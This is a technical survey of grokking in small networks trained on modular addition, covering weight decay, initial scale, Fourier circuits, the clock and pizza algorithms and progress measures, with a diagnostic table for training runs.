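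The same paper combines these pieces to compute polynomials that networks do not learn through ordinary training. For 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³, three multiplication networks each compute one term without its coefficient. A very sharp softmax turns each output into a nearly one-hot vector, and an addition network applies the coefficients and sums the terms. The combined network got every entry right for three such polynomials, modulo both 97 and 23. The usual failures therefore do not come from a lack of suitable weights, although the combined network is deeper than the two-layer networks that fail.

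### ReLU in place of squaring

Most experiments use ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) rather than squaring. Gromov found that his cosine weights still work with ReLU if the network is wider, but had no proof. Swaroop proved that accuracy becomes perfect as width goes to infinity, for both cosine waves and square waves, which jump between +1 and −1.

Square waves make the neuron easy to understand because the hidden sum can only be −2, 0 or 2. ReLU turns −2 and 0 into 0 and leaves 2 unchanged, so the neuron fires only when both inputs are in the positive half of their waves. The output weights then give higher scores to the answers that such pairs tend to have.

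| Neurons | Squaring, cosine weights | ReLU, cosine weights | ReLU, square in, cosine out | ReLU, square weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% | 19.4% | 14.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% | 44.5% | 33.1% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% | 79.7% | 65.1% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 99.9% |

These are Swaroop's averages for modulus 97. The three ReLU versions rank in the same order as a simple ratio, the average amount each neuron adds to the right logit divided by how much that amount varies. The ratio is 0.299 for square-wave inputs with cosine outputs, 0.281 for cosines throughout and 0.258 for square waves throughout, compared with 0.485 for squaring. Because the noise averages out with the square root of the width, a ReLU network with cosine weights should need about three times as many neurons as a squaring network, which roughly matches the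 table.

The difference arises because ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. The |x| part produces the wave in a + b because it is an even function, meaning that x and −x give the same value. The x part only adds noise because it is an odd function, where −x gives the opposite value, and odd functions produce no wave in a + b from pure cosines. This fits the experiments in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (Salah and Yevick, 2024), which found no grokking with x³ but did find generalisation with |x³|. With x + ax², the delay before generalisation became shorter as a increased.

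### Does training find these weights?

Gromov reports that training finds approximately the same solution as the formula. In his trained networks, the values of α + β − γ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent, although the weights also contained other frequencies as noise. The trained phases were not independent of one another, which improved the cancellation and let the networks reach full accuracy at a smaller width than the formula requires.

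Mohamadi and colleagues, who used the same architecture, disagree. They write in a footnote, without giving measurements, that in their experience gradient descent did not seem to find this solution. In Salah and Yevick's squaring networks, some neurons had wave-like weights and others had no visible period. The networks still grokked, which Salah and Yevick describe as an apparent contradiction of Gromov.

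Irregular neurons are evidence against Gromov's solution only if they affect the network's accuracy. In Swaroop's trained ReLU networks, deleting all the neurons without a clear period changed accuracy by an average of only 0.0004 over 15 seeds. In every remaining neuron, the strongest frequency was the same in all three sets of weights, and the output phase matched the sum of the input phases almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.9986). However, the input weights were square waves rather than Gromov's cosines. Three runs with squaring instead of ReLU, which is closer to Gromov's setting, gave a correlation above 0.999 after Swaroop excluded neurons whose weights had shrunk to zero.

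Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, reach a similar conclusion for ReLU networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113. For each neuron, they kept only the strongest frequency in the output weights and the same frequency in the input weights. The phases again obeyed the condition, and for subtraction they obeyed the matching rule α − β = γ. The reduced networks added almost perfectly even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong. When Liu and Lu replaced ReLU after training with squaring or a mirror-image ReLU, test accuracy stayed the same or improved, as one would expect if only the even part of the function matters.

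There is good evidence for the mechanism, in which each neuron has a single frequency and obeys the phase condition. The evidence for the exact weights is weaker, and with ReLU the cosine shape is wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues may have meant the exact weights. Their trained networks may also actually differ, because they penalized the largest single weight and Gromov did not.

Measuring their networks would settle whether Gromov is right. For each neuron, one would take the Fourier transforms of u, v and w and record each one's strongest frequency, with that frequency's phase and share of the total power. If Gromov is right, the three frequencies agree, each accounts for nearly all the power in its transform, and α + β − γ is close to zero. If the phases were unrelated, α + β − γ would be spread evenly around the circle. One would then replace all the weights with ideal cosines that have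 the measured frequencies and phases, and test the network again. When Swaroop did this with the ReLU networks, accuracy stayed at 99.96%, even though the original input weights were square waves.

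## Setting weight decay, initial scale, optimizer and width

Training can find weights close to Gromov's, but the settings determine whether it does so within the training budget and how long the network only memorises first. Weight decay usually has the largest effect, and the best values for the other settings depend on it.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

Once a network gets every training pair right, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by making its logits larger, which raises the probability it assigns to the right answers. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this tension causes grokking. They define a circuit as a mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller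 weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). If a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both fit the training set, training can lower the total penalty by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

On this account, grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this with a toy model made of two fixed lookup tables, in which gradient descent adjusted only the tables' strengths. The test loss fell late, as in grokking. It never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell without delay when both tables learned at the same speed. The paper does not explain why real networks learn the generalising circuit slowly.

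A memorising circuit has to store every new training pair, while a circuit that has learned the rule does not. Memorising should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, and below some critical size it should be more efficient than generalising. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using random answers to get pure memorisation and large training sets to get almost pure generalisation. The memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits when they had more pairs to store, but the generalising networks did not. Efficiency also varied a lot between seeds.

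The theory predicted that a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a small enough part of the table ("ungrokking"). As predicted, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero around a particular training set size, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The theory also allowed for networks that settle at intermediate test accuracy. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs (12–16% of the table) ended there. This is weaker evidence, because many other runs paused at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before reaching 100%, and those six might have done the same with more training.

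Weight decay more than halved the data Power and colleagues needed, which is compatible with Varma and colleagues' finding that the strength of decay does not affect the critical size. Varma and colleagues measured where training ended up, while Power and colleagues counted successes within a fixed number of updates, and stronger decay can bring the same result sooner.

### How strong, and for how long

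Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each update, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay coefficient, so any change that depends on decay takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) updates. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derived this scaling for the delay before generalisation and tested it on a grid of 7,560 two-layer networks that learned addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decays. The time at which test accuracy began to rise followed 1/(ηλ), both in these networks and in 1,890 transformers, which the theory does not strictly cover.

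The weight decay sweep in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* is an independent check of the scaling. It used four-layer networks, a learning rate of 0.03, cross-entropy and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The last column is the product of the learning rate, weight decay and delay, which should be constant if the scaling holds.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) | Product |
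|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 0.58 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 0.66 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 0.76 |
| 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 6 | training set never fitted | – |

The product of weight decay and grokking delay barely changes as the decay rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. If the product stayed the same at a decay of 0.00001, the delay would be over two million steps, so those runs probably ended too early. The paper describes a narrow range of decay in which grokking occurs, but the lower end of that range seems to depend on the number of training steps allowed.

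Doubling the best weight decay value stopped the network from fitting even the training set. Too much decay can also do harm later in training. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with squaring neurons that generalised and then lost both training and test accuracy, because strong decay had shrunk their weights almost to zero. They saw this only with adaptive optimizers, such as AdamW, and with activations of degree higher than 1.

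### Can a network grok without weight decay?

Networks can generalise without weight decay. The 2022 division run did, as did Doshi and colleagues' two-layer networks, which were trained with squared loss. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their theory incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself is also biased towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay.

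With cross-entropy, however, runs without weight decay often stall, and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* traces this to rounding errors. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The softmax divides the exponential of the right answer's logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Once that logit exceeds the others by more than about 16, their exponentials are too small to change the sum, so the computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The right answer's logit then gets no gradient, and learning stops even though the network has not found the rule.

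Margins become this large because, once the network has fitted the training set, scaling up its logits lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In the paper's networks, the gradient soon pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits. Weight decay pulls the weights back along that direction, which helps explain why it works so reliably.

The paper tested the explanation on networks with two hidden layers, trained without weight decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 113. With the ordinary softmax, test accuracy stayed at chance. Replacing the softmax's exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits (StableMax) made the networks grok. With somewhat larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise under the ordinary softmax but stopped rising when the rounding errors began, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic. Removing the part of each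 gradient that lies along the current weights (⊥Grad) eliminated the delay, and one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 updates.

The StableMax networks generalised while their weight norm was growing, which counts against the popular idea that generalisation begins when the norm falls to a certain level. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* supports that idea with five networks of width 512 that grokked at similar norms, but all five used weight decay and each was run with only one seed.

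Squared loss avoids the problem because it penalises logits that overshoot their targets. Squared loss seems to be enough only for shallow networks, since networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings.

### Coupled and decoupled decay

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Coupled decay adds λ times the weight to the gradient before this division, while decoupled decay, used in AdamW, shrinks the weight separately. Under coupled decay, the decay term is also divided by this estimate, so weights with small gradients decay more strongly.

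*Grokking Can Be Steered* shows that coupled weight decay can leave many neurons nearly unused. With Adam and coupled decay, 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer had outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average. Matching each neuron's decay to the size of its gradient brought nearly all of them into use, and the network still used the same Fourier method. The effect also appeared in a language model with 30 million weights, where coupled decay left 24% of feedforward neurons nearly unused, compared with 0.9% for AdamW.

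Idle neurons have some advantages. The network that had them kept its test accuracy above 90% until 62% of its neurons were removed, smallest first, compared with 20% for a network that used all its neurons. It also learned subtraction in 640 epochs instead of 1,540, largely by using the idle neurons. The network that used all its neurons tolerated random deletions better. Anyone who counts the neurons in a learned circuit should therefore say which kind of decay they used.

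### Initial scale and the kernel regime

The larger the initial weights, the less the hidden layer has to change to fit the training set. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights and has to rise by 1. If both weights start at 10, they need to grow by only half a percent, to about 10.05. If both start at 0.1, they have to grow tenfold, to about 1.

A network with large initial weights can fit its training set while its hidden features barely change. This is the kernel regime (also called lazy training), in which training only recombines the network's initial features. For modular addition, random features generalise poorly unless the training set covers much more of the addition table. To generalise better, the network has to enter the feature learning regime, where the hidden layer changes.

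Kumar and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues explain grokking as a late move from the first regime to the second. Pracher and colleagues report that Kumar's group turned grokking on and off in several tasks, including modular addition, by adjusting how lazy the training was. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* reports that Lyu's group proved that, for initial weights of scale α and small weight decay λ, the switch comes after a time proportional to (log α)/λ. The logarithm makes sense because decay shrinks the weights exponentially. Doubling the initial scale therefore adds a fixed amount to the delay, while halving the weight decay doubles the whole delay.

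Pracher and colleagues offer an explanation of what drives the move. They describe the kernel regime by the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how strongly training can shift the outputs in each direction. For networks without biases, trained with squared loss and coupled decay, they prove that the initial fit stops short in every direction, leaving an error of

$$\text{unfitted fraction}=\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda+D\lambda}$$

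Here Λ is the kernel's strength in that direction, λ is the decay (rescaled to match the loss), and D is the number of layers of weights in a ReLU network. If Dλ = 0.02, the remaining error is 2% in a direction of strength 1 and 67% in a direction of strength 0.01. The largest relative errors are therefore in the directions that the current features represent worst. These errors continue to change the features after training accuracy has levelled off, and under further assumptions they strengthen the Fourier waves needed for addition.

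In a network trained on addition modulo 97, wave patterns in the kernel sharpened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had levelled off. The 1/(ηλ) timing alone would not be evidence of feature learning, since models with fixed features can also show it, as Pracher and colleagues note.

The most direct experiment on initial scale is in *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025). They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 70% of the addition table modulo 113 and changed only a factor that multiplied the initial weights. They define grokking as taking longer to generalise after fitting the training set than it took to fit it, and the network did this when the factor was above about 0.4. Below that, training and test accuracy rose closer together. The networks learned single-frequency neurons in both cases, so the delay did not lead to a better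 solution.

If anything, the networks that learned steadily were better, because they could lose more of their weights before accuracy fell. With small initial weights and stronger decay, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5%. Raising the decay by another 30% stopped the network from learning at all. The advantage disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, so it is not a general benefit of small initial weights.

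### Optimizer, depth and activation

Weight decay values do not transfer between optimizers. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* uses a decay of 0.001 for its SGD networks and 5 for its AdamW transformer, and describes the second as 5,000 times stronger. Multiplying each decay by its learning rate and allowing for SGD's momentum reduces the difference to a factor of about 17.

Networks can grok with most standard optimizers. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, they did so with Adam and all eight alternatives tested, including Muon, Lion and Shampoo. Networks trained using only the sign of each gradient entry, or with fixed random connections in place of the backward pass, fitted the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs.

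Unlike Adam, Muon moves a weight matrix by roughly equal amounts along all the directions present in its gradient, including those where the gradient is weak. Egalitarian gradient descent uses a similar idea, and *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* cites work in which such updates shorten the delay. The paper's own experiments used a momentum-free relative of Muon to test whether a flat training loss means that learning has stopped. In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, the training loss varied by less than 8% between updates 4,500 and 12,000, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

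That paper also describes a useful way to check a run that seems stuck, which is to fit a new output layer to the hidden features using only the training pairs, then test it on the held-out pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy in these runs more than 3,000 updates before the network did.

Too much weight decay is a likelier explanation than depth for the failure of four-layer networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. The paper reports that four-layer networks consistently fail to grok, but the five failed runs never fitted the training set. Four-layer networks grokked in all five runs with a higher learning rate, a width of 512 and a quarter of the decay. The wider network also failed to fit when it had the original decay. In the formula above, D multiplies λ, so deeper networks might tolerate less decay, although the formula doesn't strictly apply to these networks. The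 paper's eight-layer networks grokked in three of five runs, but they also had residual connections, normalisation and twice the width, so they are weak evidence about the effect of depth.

The best activation function also depends on the weight decay. With the lighter decay, networks with GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) had a mean delay of 45,600 steps, compared with 196,800 for ReLU. In the narrower networks with stronger decay, GELU failed in all five runs, while ReLU succeeded in two.

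The number of seeds matters as much as any of these choices. The paper picked a weight decay of 5 for its transformer because three seeds had a mean delay of 24,000 steps. With five seeds, the mean was 50,800 steps, the same as the five-seed mean for a decay of 1. The paper's conclusion that transformers take 1.9 times as long as feedforward networks is based on those five runs, whose delays had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps.

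### Width, and which neurons memorise

A network needs enough neurons to hold the solution, and the hand-built networks of the previous section give a rough idea of how many. Beyond that minimum, the effect of width is clearest when some of the training answers are wrong. Liu and Lu varied the width from 17 to 4,097 neurons and found double descent, in which test error first rose with width, peaked near the point where the network could just fit all the wrong answers, and then fell again. Stronger weight decay moved the peak to larger widths, so changing the decay can also change the best width. Past the peak, ReLU networks kept improving as neurons were added, while squaring and GELU networks eventually stopped improving. Wider networks also memorised faster, which would by itself make the measured delay longer.

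Wrong training answers can also reveal which neurons memorise, because the rule cannot produce them. Doshi and colleagues trained squaring networks on half of an addition table, with 35% of the training answers randomised. Without regularisation, the network learned the wrong answers and still got nearly every test pair right. Some of its neurons had periodic weights and the others did not. When neurons were deleted starting with the least periodic, the network lost the wrong answers but kept its high test accuracy. Starting with the most periodic had the opposite effect.

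With moderate weight decay, these networks first grokked and then unlearned the wrong answers, so their training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65% while test accuracy stayed near 100%. Nearly all the neurons had become periodic. Dropout had a similar effect, but batch normalisation kept the memorising neurons and reduced their output.

The division was less clean in Liu and Lu's ReLU networks. Deleting the neurons that seemed to memorise helped when few answers were wrong, but much less than keeping every neuron and filtering out all but its main frequency. Individual neurons therefore seem to hold both the rule and memorised answers. The two studies used different activations and losses, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Stopping training early is not a good way to avoid memorising errors here, because Liu and Lu's networks learned the wrong answers slightly faster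 than the right ones.

### Diagnosing a run

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy never gets near 100% | Too much weight decay, or a network that is too small | Halve the decay, then increase the width |
| Training accuracy is perfect, test accuracy stays at chance and the training loss is above zero | Learning rate × decay is too small for the budget, or there is too little data | Raise the decay, train for longer or add training pairs |
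| Training loss is exactly zero on many pairs and test accuracy has stopped rising | Rounding errors in the softmax | Add weight decay, compute the loss in 64-bit arithmetic or use StableMax |
| Training and test accuracy rise together when a delay is wanted | Small initial weights or a large training share | Increase the initial scale or show less of the table |
| Test accuracy settles at an intermediate level | Training set close to the critical size | Train for longer, then add pairs |
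| Both accuracies collapse after generalisation | Strong decay has shrunk the weights almost to nothing | Lower the decay |
| Test accuracy is near 100% but training accuracy is lower | Wrong answers in the training set | Check the training pairs the network gets wrong |
| Many neurons have tiny outgoing weights | Coupled decay with Adam | Switch to AdamW |
| Some seeds generalise much later than others, or not at all | Ordinary variation near the limit of the budget | Run more seeds and report the failures |

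## Reading the algorithm out of a network trained on modular addition

A small transformer that has learned modular addition can have more than 200,000 weights, and nothing marks which of them compute the sum. To find these weights, researchers take the Fourier transform of the embeddings and neuron weights, look for a few dominant frequencies, and fit the logits with cosines of a + b − c at those frequencies. They then remove the frequencies to see how much the loss rises, and repeat the measurements on checkpoints saved during training.

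Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered this procedure from a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The model had four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of the addition table using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. It fitted the training set early and reached near-perfect test accuracy after roughly 10,000 epochs.

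### Finding the frequencies

Each of the 128 embedding dimensions assigns a number to every residue, so we can treat it as a curve over the residues 0 to 112. The Fourier transform measures how closely the curve follows a cosine and a sine of each frequency k. Squaring both results and adding over all dimensions j gives the total power at that frequency:

$$P(k)=\sum_j\left[\Big(\sum_a E_j(a)\cos\tfrac{2\pi ka}{p}\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_a E_j(a)\sin\tfrac{2\pi ka}{p}\Big)^2\right]$$

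Random embeddings would have about 1.8% of their power at each of the 56 frequencies. The trained network's embeddings had significant power at only six, and later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Because the embeddings can contain a frequency that the rest of the network doesn't use, it is safer to identify the key frequencies from the map between neurons and logits, as Nanda and colleagues did for their other runs. Networks trained from four other seeds each used three or four frequencies, and which ones varied by seed.

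In two-layer networks with one-hot inputs, the neurons can collectively use nearly every frequency, so a spectrum summed over all neurons looks flat. Researchers then have to take the Fourier transform of each neuron's weights separately, as Swaroop did.

### From embeddings to logits

Write w for 2πk/113. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), but the answer depends on a + b, and getting a wave in a + b takes products:

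$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Attention can supply products. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention between a and b, with less than half a percent going to the equals sign itself. If A is the share that goes to a, and v(a) is what the head copies from a, the head's output is

$$A\,v(a)+(1-A)\,v(b)=\tfrac12\big[v(a)+v(b)\big]+\big(A-\tfrac12\big)\big[v(a)-v(b)\big]$$

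In the trained network, A − ½ was almost exactly a wave in a minus the same wave in b, so the last term multiplied waves in a by waves in b. Two of the four heads worked this way, each at a single frequency. The other two had opposite attention patterns and copied nearly the same information, so their products cancelled and together they only enlarged the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suspect this made up for weight decay on the embeddings.

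The neurons do the rest of the multiplication. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. The map from neurons to logits used only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. For example, the neurons' combined output along the cosine direction for frequency 42 was about 64.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 68.5 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is close to a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). Multiplying the outputs along the cosine and sine directions by cos(wc) and sin(wc), respectively, and adding them gives cos(w(a + b − c)), the same wave that Gromov's formula produces.

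Fitting the logits is then a regression with five coefficients, one for each frequency. This regression explained 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits (113 possible answers for each of 12,769 input pairs).

### Removing frequencies

A good fit shows that the waves are there. To test whether the network depends on them, Nanda and colleagues deleted the components used in their explanation and, in a separate test, kept only those components.

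| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in those neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Replace the logits with five fitted cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output reads | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The original loss already corresponds to a probability of 0.9999998 for the right answer, which leaves little room for the improvements the paper emphasizes. The small losses mainly show that the network can do without the discarded parts. The last row is stronger evidence, because guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did not.

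*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also applies the read-out to a diffusion model that adds numbers given as images, and finds periodic features that combine through the same identities. The analysis covers the simplest case, in which each number has only one image.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm described above the "clock" because it adds angles as a clock hand does. They argued that some networks use another method, the "pizza". They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant so that it could not multiply. Both kinds arranged the numbers in circles.

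The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway to the rim. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the same direction but further out, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

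In symbols, the midpoint is

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Its direction gives half the answer's angle, up to half a turn. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, since 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock both double to 2 o'clock. Absolute values are enough to do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can make an absolute value. The resulting logit is

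$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. On the clock face, 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and therefore doesn't identify the sum. With an odd modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite points still give weak logits, so the network needs other frequencies for those pairs.

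Zhong and colleagues test for that factor with a ratio they call distance irrelevance. They group the input pairs by a − b, then divide the average standard deviation of the correct answer's logit within the groups by its standard deviation over all pairs. The ratio is near 0 if the logit depends only on a − b, and they take values below about 0.4 as a sign of the pizza algorithm. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input embeddings. The gradients should match if the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, and generally differ if it multiplies them.

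| Measure | Ordinary attention ("clock") | Constant attention ("pizza") |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy with only the six largest components of the embeddings | 100% | 91.4% |

Constant attention adds the embeddings by design, so the high gradient symmetricity in the last column is not very informative. The measure is more useful for networks that mix learned and constant attention. Zhong and colleagues varied the proportions and found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention grew. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share of learned attention.

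Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met their standard for circles. Other embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Some of these may fail the test only because one component mixes several frequencies, not because the network uses a new algorithm, but they left these cases for later study.

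### ReLU neurons as rectangles under a curve

Nanda and colleagues did not explain how ReLU neurons produce the products, and Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling of the angle only by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain it for networks with constant attention. (They label the attention rate the opposite way round from Zhong and colleagues, which is easy to miss when comparing the papers.)

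For each frequency, a group of neurons shares the same wave with different phases φ. The output phase of each neuron is 2φ. This is Gromov's phase condition again, with equal input phases because constant attention treats a and b alike. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, the sum over the group approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

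Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, and its weights set the width. The sum is accurate if the phases are spread evenly around the circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a similar pooling of noisy neurons as majority voting, which a later section covers.

In the main network, the sum of the rectangles differed from the integral by only 3–5%. Yip and colleagues also proved from the weights alone, without running all 3,481 pairs, that the error was at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency. These bounds are loose, but a wrong explanation would not normally yield any. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, and the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

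The main network also shows how a logit fit can mislead. It had constant attention, so it should use the pizza algorithm, yet the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula only 86%. The clock formula fit better because most neurons had a second, weaker frequency, exactly double the main one. This second frequency adds most to the right answer's logit when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm fails. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value half of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

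Zhong and colleagues had also seen these doubled frequencies, but thought they mattered little to the final predictions. They had also compared the formulas after reducing the embeddings to one circle at a time, which removes the second frequency, and the pizza formula then fit better, by 99% to 75%. Anyone using logits to identify the algorithm should therefore fit them before and after isolating each frequency. The Fourier spectrum cannot distinguish the clock from the pizza, because both start from the same circles.

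### One scheme or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one scheme. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Among the hours 1 to 12, those that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 5 is in both sets. Each set is a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup.

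The integers modulo a prime have no useful subgroups, but they do have approximate cosets. With a wave of frequency 11 modulo 66, adding 6 to the input moves the wave by exactly one full turn, so a neuron with this wave responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. Modulo 67, adding 6 moves the wave by 66/67 of a turn, so the neuron responds almost identically to 0 and 6, and a little less so to 0 and 12. Adding 1, by contrast, moves the wave by 59 degrees. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of residues to which its neurons respond similarly, and adding up the scores from several frequencies picks out the one residue that belongs to all the sets.

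McCracken and colleagues prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses m random frequencies with equal weight, the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm, provided that

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

where n is the modulus. For a 90% chance of a margin above a tenth of the maximum score, this gives six frequencies for modulus 113 and only 13 for a modulus of one million. The number grows like log n.

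The theorem does not guarantee that training will stop at that number, so it has to be checked in trained networks. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in clocks, pizzas and ordinary feedforward networks over a wide range of prime and composite moduli, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well. In feedforward networks with one to four hidden layers, they also replaced the neurons with fitted sine waves, and many networks kept perfect accuracy. In transformers, these simple waves worked only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

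This is strong evidence that first-layer neurons follow single waves. It is weaker evidence for approximate cosets as a separate idea, because applying ReLU to such a wave always leaves a run of neighbouring values active, so the cosets follow mathematically. The scheme is also broad enough to cover quite different calculations. The logarithmic rule for frequency counts is easier to refute. A family of networks with learned embeddings whose frequency counts grew in proportion to n, or stayed constant over a very wide range, would contradict it. An accurate network that failed when fitted waves replaced its first-layer neurons would be evidence against the whole account. The non-circular transformers of Zhong and colleagues would be a good place to look for one.

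Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs are a known exception. They use about n/2 frequencies, and adding either a learned embedding or another layer reduces the number sharply. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that training need not find Fourier features, even though they can represent modular addition.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded one clock and one pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and plotted the inputs to the neurons of one frequency for all pairs (a, b). A clock should give a circle, but both networks gave a filled disc like the pizza's midpoints, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. They also compared 703 trained networks and found that neurons in both kinds of transformer responded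 most strongly when a and b were close together. Zhong and colleagues had used this dependence on a − b to identify pizzas. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added, were clearly different. Their points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and the disc is a projection of that torus.

That makes a pure clock unlikely in these networks, but the two kinds may still differ. The remaining 1% of the variance could carry products that matter for near-opposite pairs, and the large gap in gradient symmetricity needs explaining. Projecting a clock's neuron inputs onto the disc and measuring accuracy on those pairs would test this directly.

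### Following the circuit through training

The last step is to repeat the measurements on earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while test accuracy stays flat. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It falls when a working algorithm is present, even if other components of the logits hide it. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead of memorised answers.

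| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

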